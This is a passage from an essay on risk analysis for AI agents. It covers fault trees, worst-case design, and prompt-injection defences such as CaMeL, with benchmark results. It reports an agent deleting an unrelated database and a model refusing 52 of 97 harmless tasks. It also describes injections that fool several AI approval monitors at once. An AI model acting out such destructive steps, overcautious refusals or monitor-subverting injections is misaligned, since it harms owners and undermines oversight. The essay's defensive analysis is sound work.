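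An attacker who controls the agent's output may also choose output that fools the reviewer, for example by attaching a convincing invoice. The analyst should then set the reviewer's probability of failure to 1 as well, which raises the chance to 1 in 10,000.

| Failure assumed to be certain | Chance of the payment | Multiple of the original chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| Reviewer | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
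| Model | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Cap | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Model and reviewer | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |

In a tree this simple, the ratio for each part is just 1 divided by its assumed failure probability. The model's ratio is 1,000 because someone assumed that it fails once in 1,000 conversations. If a salesperson convinces the shop that the model fails only once in a million, the calculated chance of theft falls to 1 in 100 billion and the ratio rises to a million. But if the shop assumes that the model will certainly fail, the chance of theft is still 1 in 100,000. A high ratio therefore means that much of the shop's apparent safety comes from one number, which here is one that tests can't establish once attackers choose the inputs. An international standard for medical software once required manufacturers to assume certain failure in the same way.

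These chances are for one attempt, and an attacker may make many. A cap that is off 0.01 per cent of the time is off for about 53 minutes a year. A thief who tries once will probably find it working, but a program that tries every ten minutes all year will get about five requests past it if the 53 minutes come in one stretch. If a reviewer misses one bad payment in ten, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing at least one of the five is 41 per cent.

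Engineers usually calculate risk achievement worth from a single best guess for each probability. *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2012) cites earlier findings that the ranking of parts can change noticeably once engineers allow for uncertainty in those guesses. Engineers also normally calculate the ratio for one part at a time. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, points out that a group of parts can matter a great deal even if no single member does. A company that runs ten agents on one model should therefore set all ten failure probabilities to 1 together, because the agents share the same weaknesses.

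### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying probabilities can give a badly wrong answer if the failures share a cause. NASA gives the example of three similar parts that each fail once in 1,000 times. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion. But if 1 per cent of failures come from something that affects every part, such as a manufacturing flaw, all three fail together about once in 100,000, or 10,000 times as often.

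Suppose the shop replaces its cap and its human reviewer with two more copies of the agent's model, one to check amounts and one to check paperwork. In tests, the new copies fail as rarely as the safeguards they replaced, so the calculated chance of the theft is still 1 in 100 million. If 1 per cent of the agent's bad requests come from a trick that fools all three copies, the actual chance is at least 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

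A careful engineer would notice the problem while drawing the tree, because the event "a trick fools the model" would appear under all three branches. The engineer has to give it the same name each time. NASA warns that if one failure has two names, the calculation will count it as two separate failures that both have to happen.

Using a different model for each check may not help much. According to *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would if their errors were independent, and a single prompt injection can subvert several AI monitors. In one example, three models judge a payment after reading the same invoice email. A good forgery might fool all three, whereas a person who telephones the supplier has separate evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a group of AI reviewers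 is separated, but cautions that even a high score can't rule out a connection that nobody included in the analysis.

Shared causes can dominate the risk in real plants too. One NRC document lists cut sets for emergency reactor shutdown systems. For one group of reactors, three cut sets make up about 98 per cent of the calculated chance of failure when operators don't intervene, and their labels suggest that each involves similar parts failing together. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires an alternate power source to have "minimum potential for common mode failure" with the supplies it backs up.

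Worst-case output analysis automatically accounts for one kind of shared cause, because an analyst who assumes that a model might output anything doesn't count any safeguard that depends on a model's judgement. But the analyst can still miss a cause that external safeguards share. The shop's limit on each refund and its daily cap may both run in the same payment software, so one faulty update could remove both. An engineer who tested each limit separately might count two layers of protection. A fault tree would show the faulty update as a single event that defeats both.

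### Failures that nobody listed

A fault tree covers only the failures that someone thought to include. NASA says engineers generally leave out *errors of commission*, in which a person takes a wrong action rather than omitting a necessary one. It is hard to limit the range of possible wrong actions or to estimate their probabilities. The most damaging mistakes AI agents make are often errors of commission. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted a database unrelated to its job.

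The software around an agent can also fail in ways that nobody listed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined records of failed agent runs. In 45 per cent of one hand-crafted set of failures, the model provider's content filter crashed the run, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The usual classifications of agent failures had no category for this.

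Worst-case output analysis requires a complete list of output channels, which is usually much shorter than a list of causes. It doesn't need the causes because a limit such as a refund cap applies whatever led to the bad request.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways engineers look for events missing from a fault tree. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), an engineer works out how each component could fail and what would follow. NASA recommends FMEA as a check on a fault tree but not as a replacement, because FMEA doesn't show how failures combine.

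An *event tree* starts from one event and branches according to whether each safeguard works. It can show outcomes of different sizes. For example, a bad request might cost the shop nothing, take an hour of a reviewer's time or cost the shop $50,000.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) can find harm that happens without any component breaking. At PocketOS, the access key was valid and the hosting company's software carried out the deletion request correctly. An analyst using STPA would ask when obeying a valid deletion request is unsafe.

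### Where likelihood matters

The shop can't learn from worst-case output analysis which of its problems is most likely to cost it money. Suppose that once in every 100,000 conversations, a thief uses a manager's stolen password to request $50,000. The cap doesn't apply to managers, and the reviewer misses one such request in ten. The chance of a theft by this route is 1 in a million per conversation, 100 times the chance of a theft through the agent. A shop that looked only at its agent could spend months tightening the agent's permissions and hardly reduce the risk of losing $50,000.

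Adding the stolen password to the tree also makes the model less important. The model's risk achievement worth falls from 1,000 to about 11, because the total is already much higher before the model is assumed to fail. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that leaving a source of risk out of an assessment distorts the apparent importance of everything else.

Knowing the probabilities helps engineers decide where to spend money. NASA reports that in many past analyses, fewer than 20 per cent of the basic events in a tree contributed more than 90 per cent of the top event's probability. Touzet and colleagues reproduce the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's scale, from 0 to 5, for how fully an analysis deals with uncertainty. Finding the worst case is level 1. A level 5 analysis gives the probability of every size of loss and indicates how much confidence to place in those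 probabilities. Touzet and colleagues recommend the higher levels for high-stakes decisions about AI. Level 1 is enough for a shop choosing a refund cap, but an insurer needs a higher level to set a price for covering that shop.

### How nuclear engineers use both

Nuclear regulators require a form of worst-case analysis called *deterministic safety analysis*, which engineers combine with fault trees. Engineers test a plant's design against a fixed list of severe but credible accidents, called *design basis accidents*, and the design either passes or fails. They don't estimate how likely each accident is. The IAEA's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) states that the aim is to confirm that releases of radioactive material stay below acceptable limits.

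One of these accidents is a sudden breach in the reactor's cooling system. Touzet and colleagues explain that engineers must assume the single worst failure of a safety system happens at the same time, and must show that the emergency cooling would still prevent core damage.

The shop would benefit from assuming this extra failure too. Its worst case of $10,000 assumes that the shared daily cap works. If the cap fails just as the agent starts paying a thief, five copies can again pay out $600,000 in six hours, twice the shop's reserve. To pass the nuclear test, the shop could pay refunds for missing parcels from a separate bank account that holds $10,000, has no overdraft and needs a person to top it up. Even without the cap, the thief could then take no more than $10,000 before the next top-up. The account would add little protection if the payment software topped it up automatically.

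Nuclear practice isn't always a good model for AI. In a table of criteria on the NRC's website, shared failures in plant equipment that start with a single malfunction are within the design basis and require conservative analysis, but those caused by a design defect in digital equipment are beyond the design basis and need only a best estimate. That lower standard would be too lenient for copies of an AI model, because a weakness in the model is the most obvious reason for all of them to fail at once.

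Probabilistic analysis of whole plants came later. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first broad use of event trees and fault trees on a system as complex as a nuclear plant. According to the NRC, it was one of the more controversial documents in the history of reactor safety, but engineers still use its basic approach. In 1979, a series of equipment failures and human errors damaged the reactor at Three Mile Island. Touzet and colleagues say that such a sequence was hard to predict with traditional deterministic analysis, but that the new methods were well suited to it. Engineers now estimate how often a core would be damaged, how likely it is that radioactive material would then escape, and how it would affect people and the environment.

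Deterministic analysis is still used because the probabilities are uncertain. An NRC proposal for licensing new reactors combines deterministic and probabilistic analysis, and relies on deterministic principles to allow for what engineers don't know. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* deals separately with events outside the fixed list of design-basis accidents.

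Touzet and colleagues found both worst-case and probabilistic analysis in all five industries they looked at, in different proportions. An airliner has to be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilistic assessments as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them, but engineers may use them to study a new technology. Banks rely mostly on probabilities, but regulators also make them show that they could survive a severe recession.

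### Can anyone put a number on an AI failure?

Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to AI. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that probabilistic assessment is impractical for systems built on language models. To add up frequency times damage, an analyst has to list everything that could go wrong and estimate how often each thing happens. Gutfraind and Bier think these systems are too new and complex for that, especially when attackers adapt.

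They recommend choosing from more than 100 strategies that don't require probabilities, which they collected from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields. Some limit damage directly, such as sandboxes and firebreaks (barriers that stop a failure from spreading). Others help people think, such as drawing a fault tree without numbers. Another, *maximin*, is to invest in preventing the worst outcome regardless of its probability. Maximin is very close to worst-case output analysis, though an owner who caps refunds usually limits the worst outcome instead of preventing it.

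There is little evidence so far that the catalogue helps. In an earlier study, a team used it to look for ways to reduce false answers from an AI system that drew on a knowledge base. The team judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and had already considered or used another 31 per cent. The study didn't test whether the strategies stop attackers. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safeguards can create new kinds of failure, as they did at Three Mile Island, and that probabilistic methods may become more cost-effective as data accumulates.

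In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) favour estimating the probabilities anyway. They agree that ordinary fault trees aren't enough. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers, and an AI system may fail in a way that no one has put in the diagram. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and recording the assumptions behind each estimate.

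In the shop's tree, an expert might estimate the model's failure rate at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The chance of the theft would then be between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. That range may be good enough for comparing accidental errors with other risks, but it isn't reliable for attacks, because a trick that works every time raises the failure rate to 1, far above the expert's estimate.

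Touzet and colleagues also favour quantification, but they want AI developers to use deterministic analysis as well. They argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero. But they consider a fixed list of design basis accidents unworkable for advanced AI. General-purpose models can behave in too many ways for anyone to list, they may find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can directly test for some catastrophes, such as losing control of an AI system. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that people can prove safe.

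Behaviours are hard to list, but this matters less for a narrow agent. For each channel, the shop can use the same design basis accident, in which the model produces the most harmful output the channel allows. But the objection about models evading rules still applies, since an agent may find a channel that isn't on the list. For a general-purpose agent with open internet access, the channels are almost as hard to list as the behaviours.

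In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on the best method after a workshop with 22 experts. The EU asks for "state of the art" risk modelling in its code of practice for AI developers but doesn't define the term. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical methods assume engineers can specify most failures in advance, whereas a language model can fail in ways that hide the error. Three of these researchers also worked on the papers by Touzet's and Wisakanto's teams, so even supporters of quantification accept that the methods aren't ready.

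A shop can combine the two approaches in its fault tree without waiting for researchers to agree, by setting the model's failure probability to 1 and estimating only the other probabilities. By the rule of three, 30,000 independent tests without a failure would support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for faults in the cap, and a program could run that many overnight on a copy of the payment software. The tests wouldn't show how often staff turn the cap off, but the shop can find that in the software's change log.

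## When do worst-case assumptions become too conservative?

The shop can assume that its agent will fail and still use it, because it has other ways to limit the damage. If an owner has no other way to limit the damage, the same assumption may rule out every useful design. Worst-case analysis can also go wrong when an analyst combines pessimistic assumptions that can't all be true at once, or when a company works on preventing a remote disaster while everyday errors cost it far more. People also find ways around safeguards that block or interrupt them too often.

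### A standard that assumed certain failure

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, required manufacturers to assume a 100 per cent probability of software failure wherever a failure could create a hazard. According to the Johner Institute, which advises medical device makers, the reason given in the standard was that nobody agreed on how to estimate the probability of software failure with traditional statistics.

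A manufacturer of a machine could accept this assumption, because a physical stop or a limited motor would still protect the patient. A manufacturer of standalone software had no such hardware to rely on. The institute gives the example of a program that could display the wrong drug. If the program does so nearly every time, the patient avoids harm only if someone notices or the drug happens to be harmless. The calculated probability of harm is then between 1 and 100 per cent, which is rarely acceptable. Better programming couldn't lower it, because the standard fixed the probability of failure regardless of the software's quality.

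Georg Heidenreich, who followed the working group's discussions, says the standard's assumption that software will fail was meant only for choosing the software's safety class, which determines how much documentation and testing it needs. It was not meant for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. The 2015 amendment made this explicit. Manufacturers still assume a failure probability of 1 when they choose the safety class, but they can use realistic estimates when they assess risk.

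Realistic estimates have their own problems. The institute suggests that new software should fail at most once in 100 uses if its developers follow good practice and test nearly all the code. This rule of thumb wouldn't hold for an AI model whose users are trying to mislead it. The institute also advises manufacturers to tell stubborn auditors that a single successful test refutes the assumed 100 per cent probability of failure. But that assumption was a convention for when nobody knew the true probability, so a successful test doesn't refute it.

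### What strict designs cost

Designers of AI agents face a similar choice between security and usefulness. In CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, the model writes its plan as a program (the code-then-execute pattern), and other software tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy. This blocks nearly all attacks in tests, but also a lot of useful work.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 tasks such as paying bills and sorting email. With no defence and no attack, an agent completed 64 per cent of the tasks. It completed 30 per cent with CaMeL and 6 per cent with IsolateGPT, which runs each application in its own container. By comparison, the sandbox in Jing's experiment wrongly refused 11 per cent of ordinary tasks.

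AgentDojo is also fairly easy for agents that follow fixed plans. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. For example, a checkout page may contain an instruction to log in first, which the agent couldn't have known about when it wrote its plan. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison.

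In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran AgentDojo with 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. Their table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. It also includes Progent, in which a model writes rules about which tools the agent may use, and DRIFT, which makes a plan but allows some departures from it.

| Test | No defence | DRIFT | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
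| AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini (Wen and colleagues) | 64% | 58% | 63% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, average of 15 models (Xu and colleagues) | 59% | 36% | 44% | 25% |
| AgentDyn with GPT-4o (Li and colleagues) | 53% | 30% | 7% | 0% |

CaMeL's zero should be read with some caution. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because including it would have required writing extensive policies for each group of tasks. But *ActGuard* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks under attack with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and took about three and a half minutes per attempt.

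Strict designs lower performance partly because some models can't work within the rules. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, one small model failed to produce a working program for CaMeL 68 per cent of the time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested five models on professional tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points, which implies about 27 points for the other three. The loss from strict designs should therefore shrink as models improve.

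Better models may also need the protection less. In another of the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. The researchers warn against relying on this, because in a large study, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model. Models can be overcautious even without an outside rule. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

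A safeguard can even make a system much less useful while doing little to protect it. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that Progent cut task completion by 64 to 75 per cent on three of four models, without clearly reducing successful attacks. The tests used a version of Progent adapted to agents that work through a command line, so the result may not apply to other versions.

Wen and colleagues' design avoids most of the loss in usefulness. A separate worker model reads each tool's raw output and passes back only the few pieces of information the main agent requested in advance. With this design, the agent completed 64 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks, as many as with no defence, and the share of successful attacks fell from 31 to 0.8 per cent. But 0.8 per cent is only the measured rate and could be exceeded, because an attacker's text can still get into the information passed back, and a language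 model decides whether the workers may take risky actions.

Whether 0.8 per cent is good enough depends on what one successful attack can do. A shop that has capped its losses at $10,000 could reasonably choose this design over CaMeL for its extra usefulness. The design would be a poor choice for an agent that could send out 200,000 customer records in one message.

Xu and colleagues designed a system that lets an agent make a payment or send a message only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and any other detail that determines whom or what the action affects. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 28 per cent of tasks.

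### How restrictions spread

CaMeL's tracking is a form of *information-flow control*, in which software gives data labels such as "untrusted" or "confidential" and blocks actions that would break a rule about those labels. Anything an agent produces from labelled data inherits the label. In a long task, the label can spread to nearly everything, a problem known as *label creep*.

Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls, and the third reads a confidential medical note. Unless something removes the confidential label, that call and the seven after it all carry it, so a strict policy might block 80 per cent of the agent's work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses this percentage to measure lost usefulness in simulations of more than 9,000 random tasks, each with 4 to 20 calls divided among several agents.

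Longer tasks had more avoidable loss when agents that needed to share data had no direct link, because the data then passed through other agents and spread the label to them. Giving the confidential work to a few dedicated agents helped. Using more agents also reduced the total loss, since each agent saw less of the data, but it created more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190.

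Even the best arrangement lost some usefulness, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers need safe ways to remove labels. Their simulation used no language models and counted calls that a policy might block, not tasks that failed. The loss in a real system could be smaller if its policy allows most confidential calls.

### Why a calendar assistant fails the strictest test

The strictest rule for protecting private data is *noninterference*, which means that nothing an outsider sees may depend on the data. An agent breaks this rule if the outsider could see any difference between two runs in which the private data differs but the outsider does exactly the same things.

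*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers an assistant that answers meeting requests with the availability of its user, Alice. If Alice is free on Tuesday in one run and busy in the other, the replies will differ, so the assistant fails the test even though it is doing exactly what she wants. She could write a policy that lists what the assistant may disclose, but she would need a new one for each task.

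Dongol proposes *relative security*, which forbids only the leaks that injection adds. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same restrictions but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. A leak is a pair of private values that an attacker can tell apart from what the agent sends out. The real agent is relatively secure if:

pairs that the real agent leaks ⊆ pairs that the reference agent leaks

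The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The attacker may use different messages on the two agents. Suppose an attacker writes "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys. The attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed, so the assistant satisfies relative security. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection can make it send the code, it fails relative security, because no meeting request would have revealed the code.

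Dongol points out that this definition can be too lenient. For example, an assistant might tell visitors whether a four-digit door code they have guessed is correct, and an injection might make it reveal the code. Given any two possible codes, a visitor could tell which is correct by guessing one of them, so the definition accepts the leak, even though an honest visitor might need thousands of guesses to find the code. A stricter version, *uniform relative security*, requires the visitor to choose a guess without knowing the code, so it rejects the leak.

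### Removing tools after the first untrusted read

Suppose that, as soon as an agent first reads untrusted text, software outside the model permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could use. Dongol's main result is a machine-checked proof that the agent is then relatively secure whatever its plan.

For example, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email contains an attacker's instruction to open a web address that includes the account number, which would send the number to the attacker. But the software revokes the agent's web tool when the agent reads the email, so the agent can't open the address. If the software revoked the tool even slightly later, the agent might open the address first.

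The proof requires a trusted planner to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and every tool call and untrusted read to go through the software that enforces the rule. It also assumes that each injected instruction can cause only one tool call, that the moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on the private data, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing or any refused requests. The proof doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine, or agents that choose each step as they go.

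It also covers only leaks. A refund agent could pay a thief without revealing any private data, so the shop would still need its refund cap.

Revoking tools also stops the agent from using them for legitimate work. Alice's assistant could read a meeting request but not answer it. This isn't a failure under relative security, because the reference agent loses the same tools. An agent that can't do anything is perfectly secure by this definition, so Dongol says designers have to check separately that an agent can still complete its tasks.

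The assistant can get its tools back for the next email by starting a new session that keeps nothing from the last one. To answer the current email, it could ask Alice for approval, but she has to approve the exact message, because if she approves only the next use of the email tool, an injected instruction can use that approval to send private data. Approving every message is safer, but she may stop reading them carefully.

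### When people stop reading

Claude Code's users approved nearly every request, which fits a wider pattern. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that, according to research, how well human approval works depends on workload, screen design, familiarity and time. If approval becomes a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its owner's policy allows. The owner's worst-case figure is then too low, because it relies on a check that nobody is really making.

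An attentive person may also lack the information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the evidence needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Suppose an agent asks a shop employee to approve an ordinary email to a supplier. The employee can't tell from the email that its prices came from a rival supplier's confidential contract.

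People also switch off requests for confirmation. During the AgentDyn tests, agents often stopped to ask and didn't finish their tasks, so Li and colleagues instructed them not to ask. That was harmless in a simulation, but a frustrated employee could give a live agent the same instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that offer to remember a user's choice, and software that predicts what the user would approve. Both reduce interruptions, but if an agent remembers permission to use a tool, an attacker can exploit that permission.

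Strict rules can reduce how often an agent interrupts people for approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note that information-flow rules lower task completion by up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo. But they argue that this comparison is unfair, because it allows the strict agent no human approvals and the undefended agent effectively unlimited ones. Many real agents ask before every important action, whereas an agent with information-flow rules needs to ask only when it can't show that an action is safe.

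Basic information-flow rules reduced the number of user approvals by up to a third without lowering task completion. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, plans around these rules and cut the number further. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user doesn't read the email properly, that one approval also covers any malicious instruction hidden in it.

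An owner can test whether human approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording how long reviewers take to decide and how often they edit or reject a request. It also recommends occasionally showing them wrong proposals that software will block before they take effect. If reviewers keep approving them, the owner should stop relying on their approval and put a firm limit on the action instead.

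### Assumptions that can't all be true

Without its shared cap, the shop's agent could pay out $100,000 an hour, but someone would stop it within six hours. A thief who took only $1,000 a day might go unnoticed for 90 days. An analyst who combines the fastest theft with the longest delay gets:

$100,000 × 24 × 90 = $216 million

This couldn't happen. A theft that fast would trigger the alarm on the first day, and the shop has only $300,000 in reserve. The mistake is to find the worst value of each factor separately:

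largest (rate × duration) ≤ (largest rate) × (largest duration)

The two sides are equal only if a single theft can be both the fastest and the longest. The shop should use the worst values that can occur together. Here, those are six hours at full speed, for a loss of $600,000, or less if the money runs out first. If a thief could disable the alarm, the theft could continue at full speed for the long delay, and only the account balance would limit the loss.

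### The American "worst case" rule

US environmental regulators once required worst-case analysis, then dropped the requirement. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which writes the rules under the Act, issued a rule for cases in which an agency couldn't obtain important information, or could do so only at exorbitant cost. The agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to publish a "worst case analysis" and say how probable that case was.

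The official record contains no reason for choosing a worst case. The CEQ later wrote in the Federal Register (1985) that the aim was apparently to stop agencies from ignoring harms merely because they were uncertain. The rule didn't specify how bad a case an agency had to imagine. McChesney (1983) wrote in *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs* that the first appeals court ruling on the rule, about a deepwater port at Galveston, Texas, had left it unclear how broad the analysis had to be.

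In 1983 the CEQ suggested applying the rule only to harms above some minimum probability. Critics objected that agencies would then neglect unlikely but severe harms, and the CEQ withdrew the idea the following year. *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (Yost, 1983) defended the rule, arguing that it applied only in rare but important cases, in which an agency wanted to do something potentially very harmful without knowing its effects.

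The CEQ then asked for comments on the rule itself. Many people complained that it had no natural limit, because anyone could make the worst case worse by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, wrote that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". In a 1984 case, a court ordered the Bureau of Land Management to analyse what would happen if certain forest herbicides caused cancer. The bureau said this would be guesswork, because no credible data suggested that the herbicides could cause cancer at any dose.

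The CEQ concluded that agencies were spending substantial time and money on analyses that didn't help anyone make decisions. This is some evidence that worst-case rules can divert effort from more useful work, but it isn't very strong. Of the 161 responses, 68 came from business and 23 from federal agencies, many of which had an interest in a lighter rule. The CEQ didn't measure how much time the analyses took or which other harms went unexamined as a result.

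The final rule, in the Federal Register (1986), replaced the worst-case analysis with four requirements. An agency that can't obtain important information must say so, explain why the information matters, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely effects using generally accepted scientific methods. It must still consider unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supports the analysis. But it doesn't have to consider pure conjecture or go beyond what courts call the "rule of reason", under which an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable".

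The CEQ said it still agreed with the old rule's goals, but that worst-case analysis was an ineffective way to achieve them and could lead to endless speculation. It also removed the requirement to weigh the need for a project against its risks during the environmental assessment, because it thought agencies should do this afterwards, when they make their decision.

O'Meara (1989), in *Worst Case Analysis*, reports that the Ninth Circuit appeals court continued to order worst-case analyses after the change, on the grounds that earlier court decisions had required them. The Supreme Court reviewed two of these cases and ruled later that year, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, that the Act requires no such analysis.

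### The minimax objection

A more general objection is that worst-case reasoning ignores everything except the worst outcome. Under the *minimax* rule, a decision-maker chooses the option with the smallest possible maximum loss. Suppose one refund agent could lose at most $10,000 and saves the shop $300 a day, while another could lose at most $9,900 and saves $10 a day. A shop following minimax would choose the second agent. It would give up more than $100,000 a year in savings to lower its maximum loss by $100, even though that loss may never happen.

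Worst-case output analysis tests whether a loss is tolerable, not whether it is the smallest possible, so it doesn't require this choice. If the shop can tolerate a $10,000 loss, both agents pass, and the shop can choose the one that saves more money. But the objection does apply to an owner who keeps reducing a loss that is already tolerable. An engineer with a month to spare should instead work on the refund agent's ordinary errors, which cost $400 a day, or $146,000 a year. Halving those errors would save $73,000 a year, while halving the $10,000 worst case would save at most $5,000 each time it happened.

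An owner should also consider the worst case of not using the agent. The employees who would otherwise issue refunds can steal too, and fraudsters can mislead them. A hospital that rejects a monitoring agent because it might miss an emergency should ask how many emergencies its staff would miss without it.

### Ways to be less conservative

The 1986 environmental rule suggests one remedy, which is to plan for the worst *credible* case instead of the worst conceivable one. Nuclear engineers do something similar with their design basis accidents. For the shop, it is credible that the same trick will work on five copies of one model, and that one faulty update will remove two limits at once. But an analyst who also assumes that the bank's fraud checks will fail on the same day should have to explain what could cause both failures.

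Another remedy is to count safeguards outside the model when assessing its risk, as medical software engineers do. The Johner Institute explains that IEC 62304 has three safety classes, from A for the lowest risk to C for the highest, though a draft of the 2026 edition has only two. A manufacturer can lower the software's class by adding protection outside it, such as a motor that physically can't turn too fast or an independent system on separate hardware. The manufacturer must show that the protection works. A monitor inside the same software system doesn't lower the class.

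The shop could apply the same principle when it chooses an agent design. If it pays the riskier refunds from a separate account that never holds more than $10,000, it doesn't also need CaMeL to protect that money. It can save its strictest and most expensive rules for the customer records.

An owner can also start with narrow permissions and widen them as evidence accumulates. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting an owner can adjust for each task and tool. The shop might at first let its agent only propose refunds, then let it pay those that match the warehouse's records, and later let it pay small claims for missing parcels.

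A clean record alone doesn't justify wider permissions, since attackers may not have tried yet. The shop should recalculate the worst case and check that staff notice planted false claims before it lets the agent pay for missing parcels.

### Does "credible" let probability back in?

Defenders of worst-case analysis can reply that nobody can judge whether a harm is credible without thinking about its probability. Weiss (1988) describes the 1986 environmental rule as a threshold that replaced worst-case analysis. The Council on Environmental Quality adopted that rule after withdrawing an explicit probability threshold, and it let an agency dismiss a harm for lack of credible evidence. The agency making that judgement usually wants the project to go ahead. Evidence may also be missing because nobody has looked for it, which was the situation the 1978 rule was written to address.

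The same problem arises with AI agents. The owner of PocketOS might well have dismissed the loss of its database as far-fetched, but anyone who checked the access key's settings could have seen that it allowed deletion. An owner can therefore apply the test of credibility to what the agent's permissions and surroundings make possible, while still assuming that the model might do any of it.

This still requires some judgements about probability. The shop has to decide whether its alarm and its cap could fail together. The owner of a medical chatbot has no list of permissions to check, so they have to decide which misunderstandings are plausible enough to plan for.
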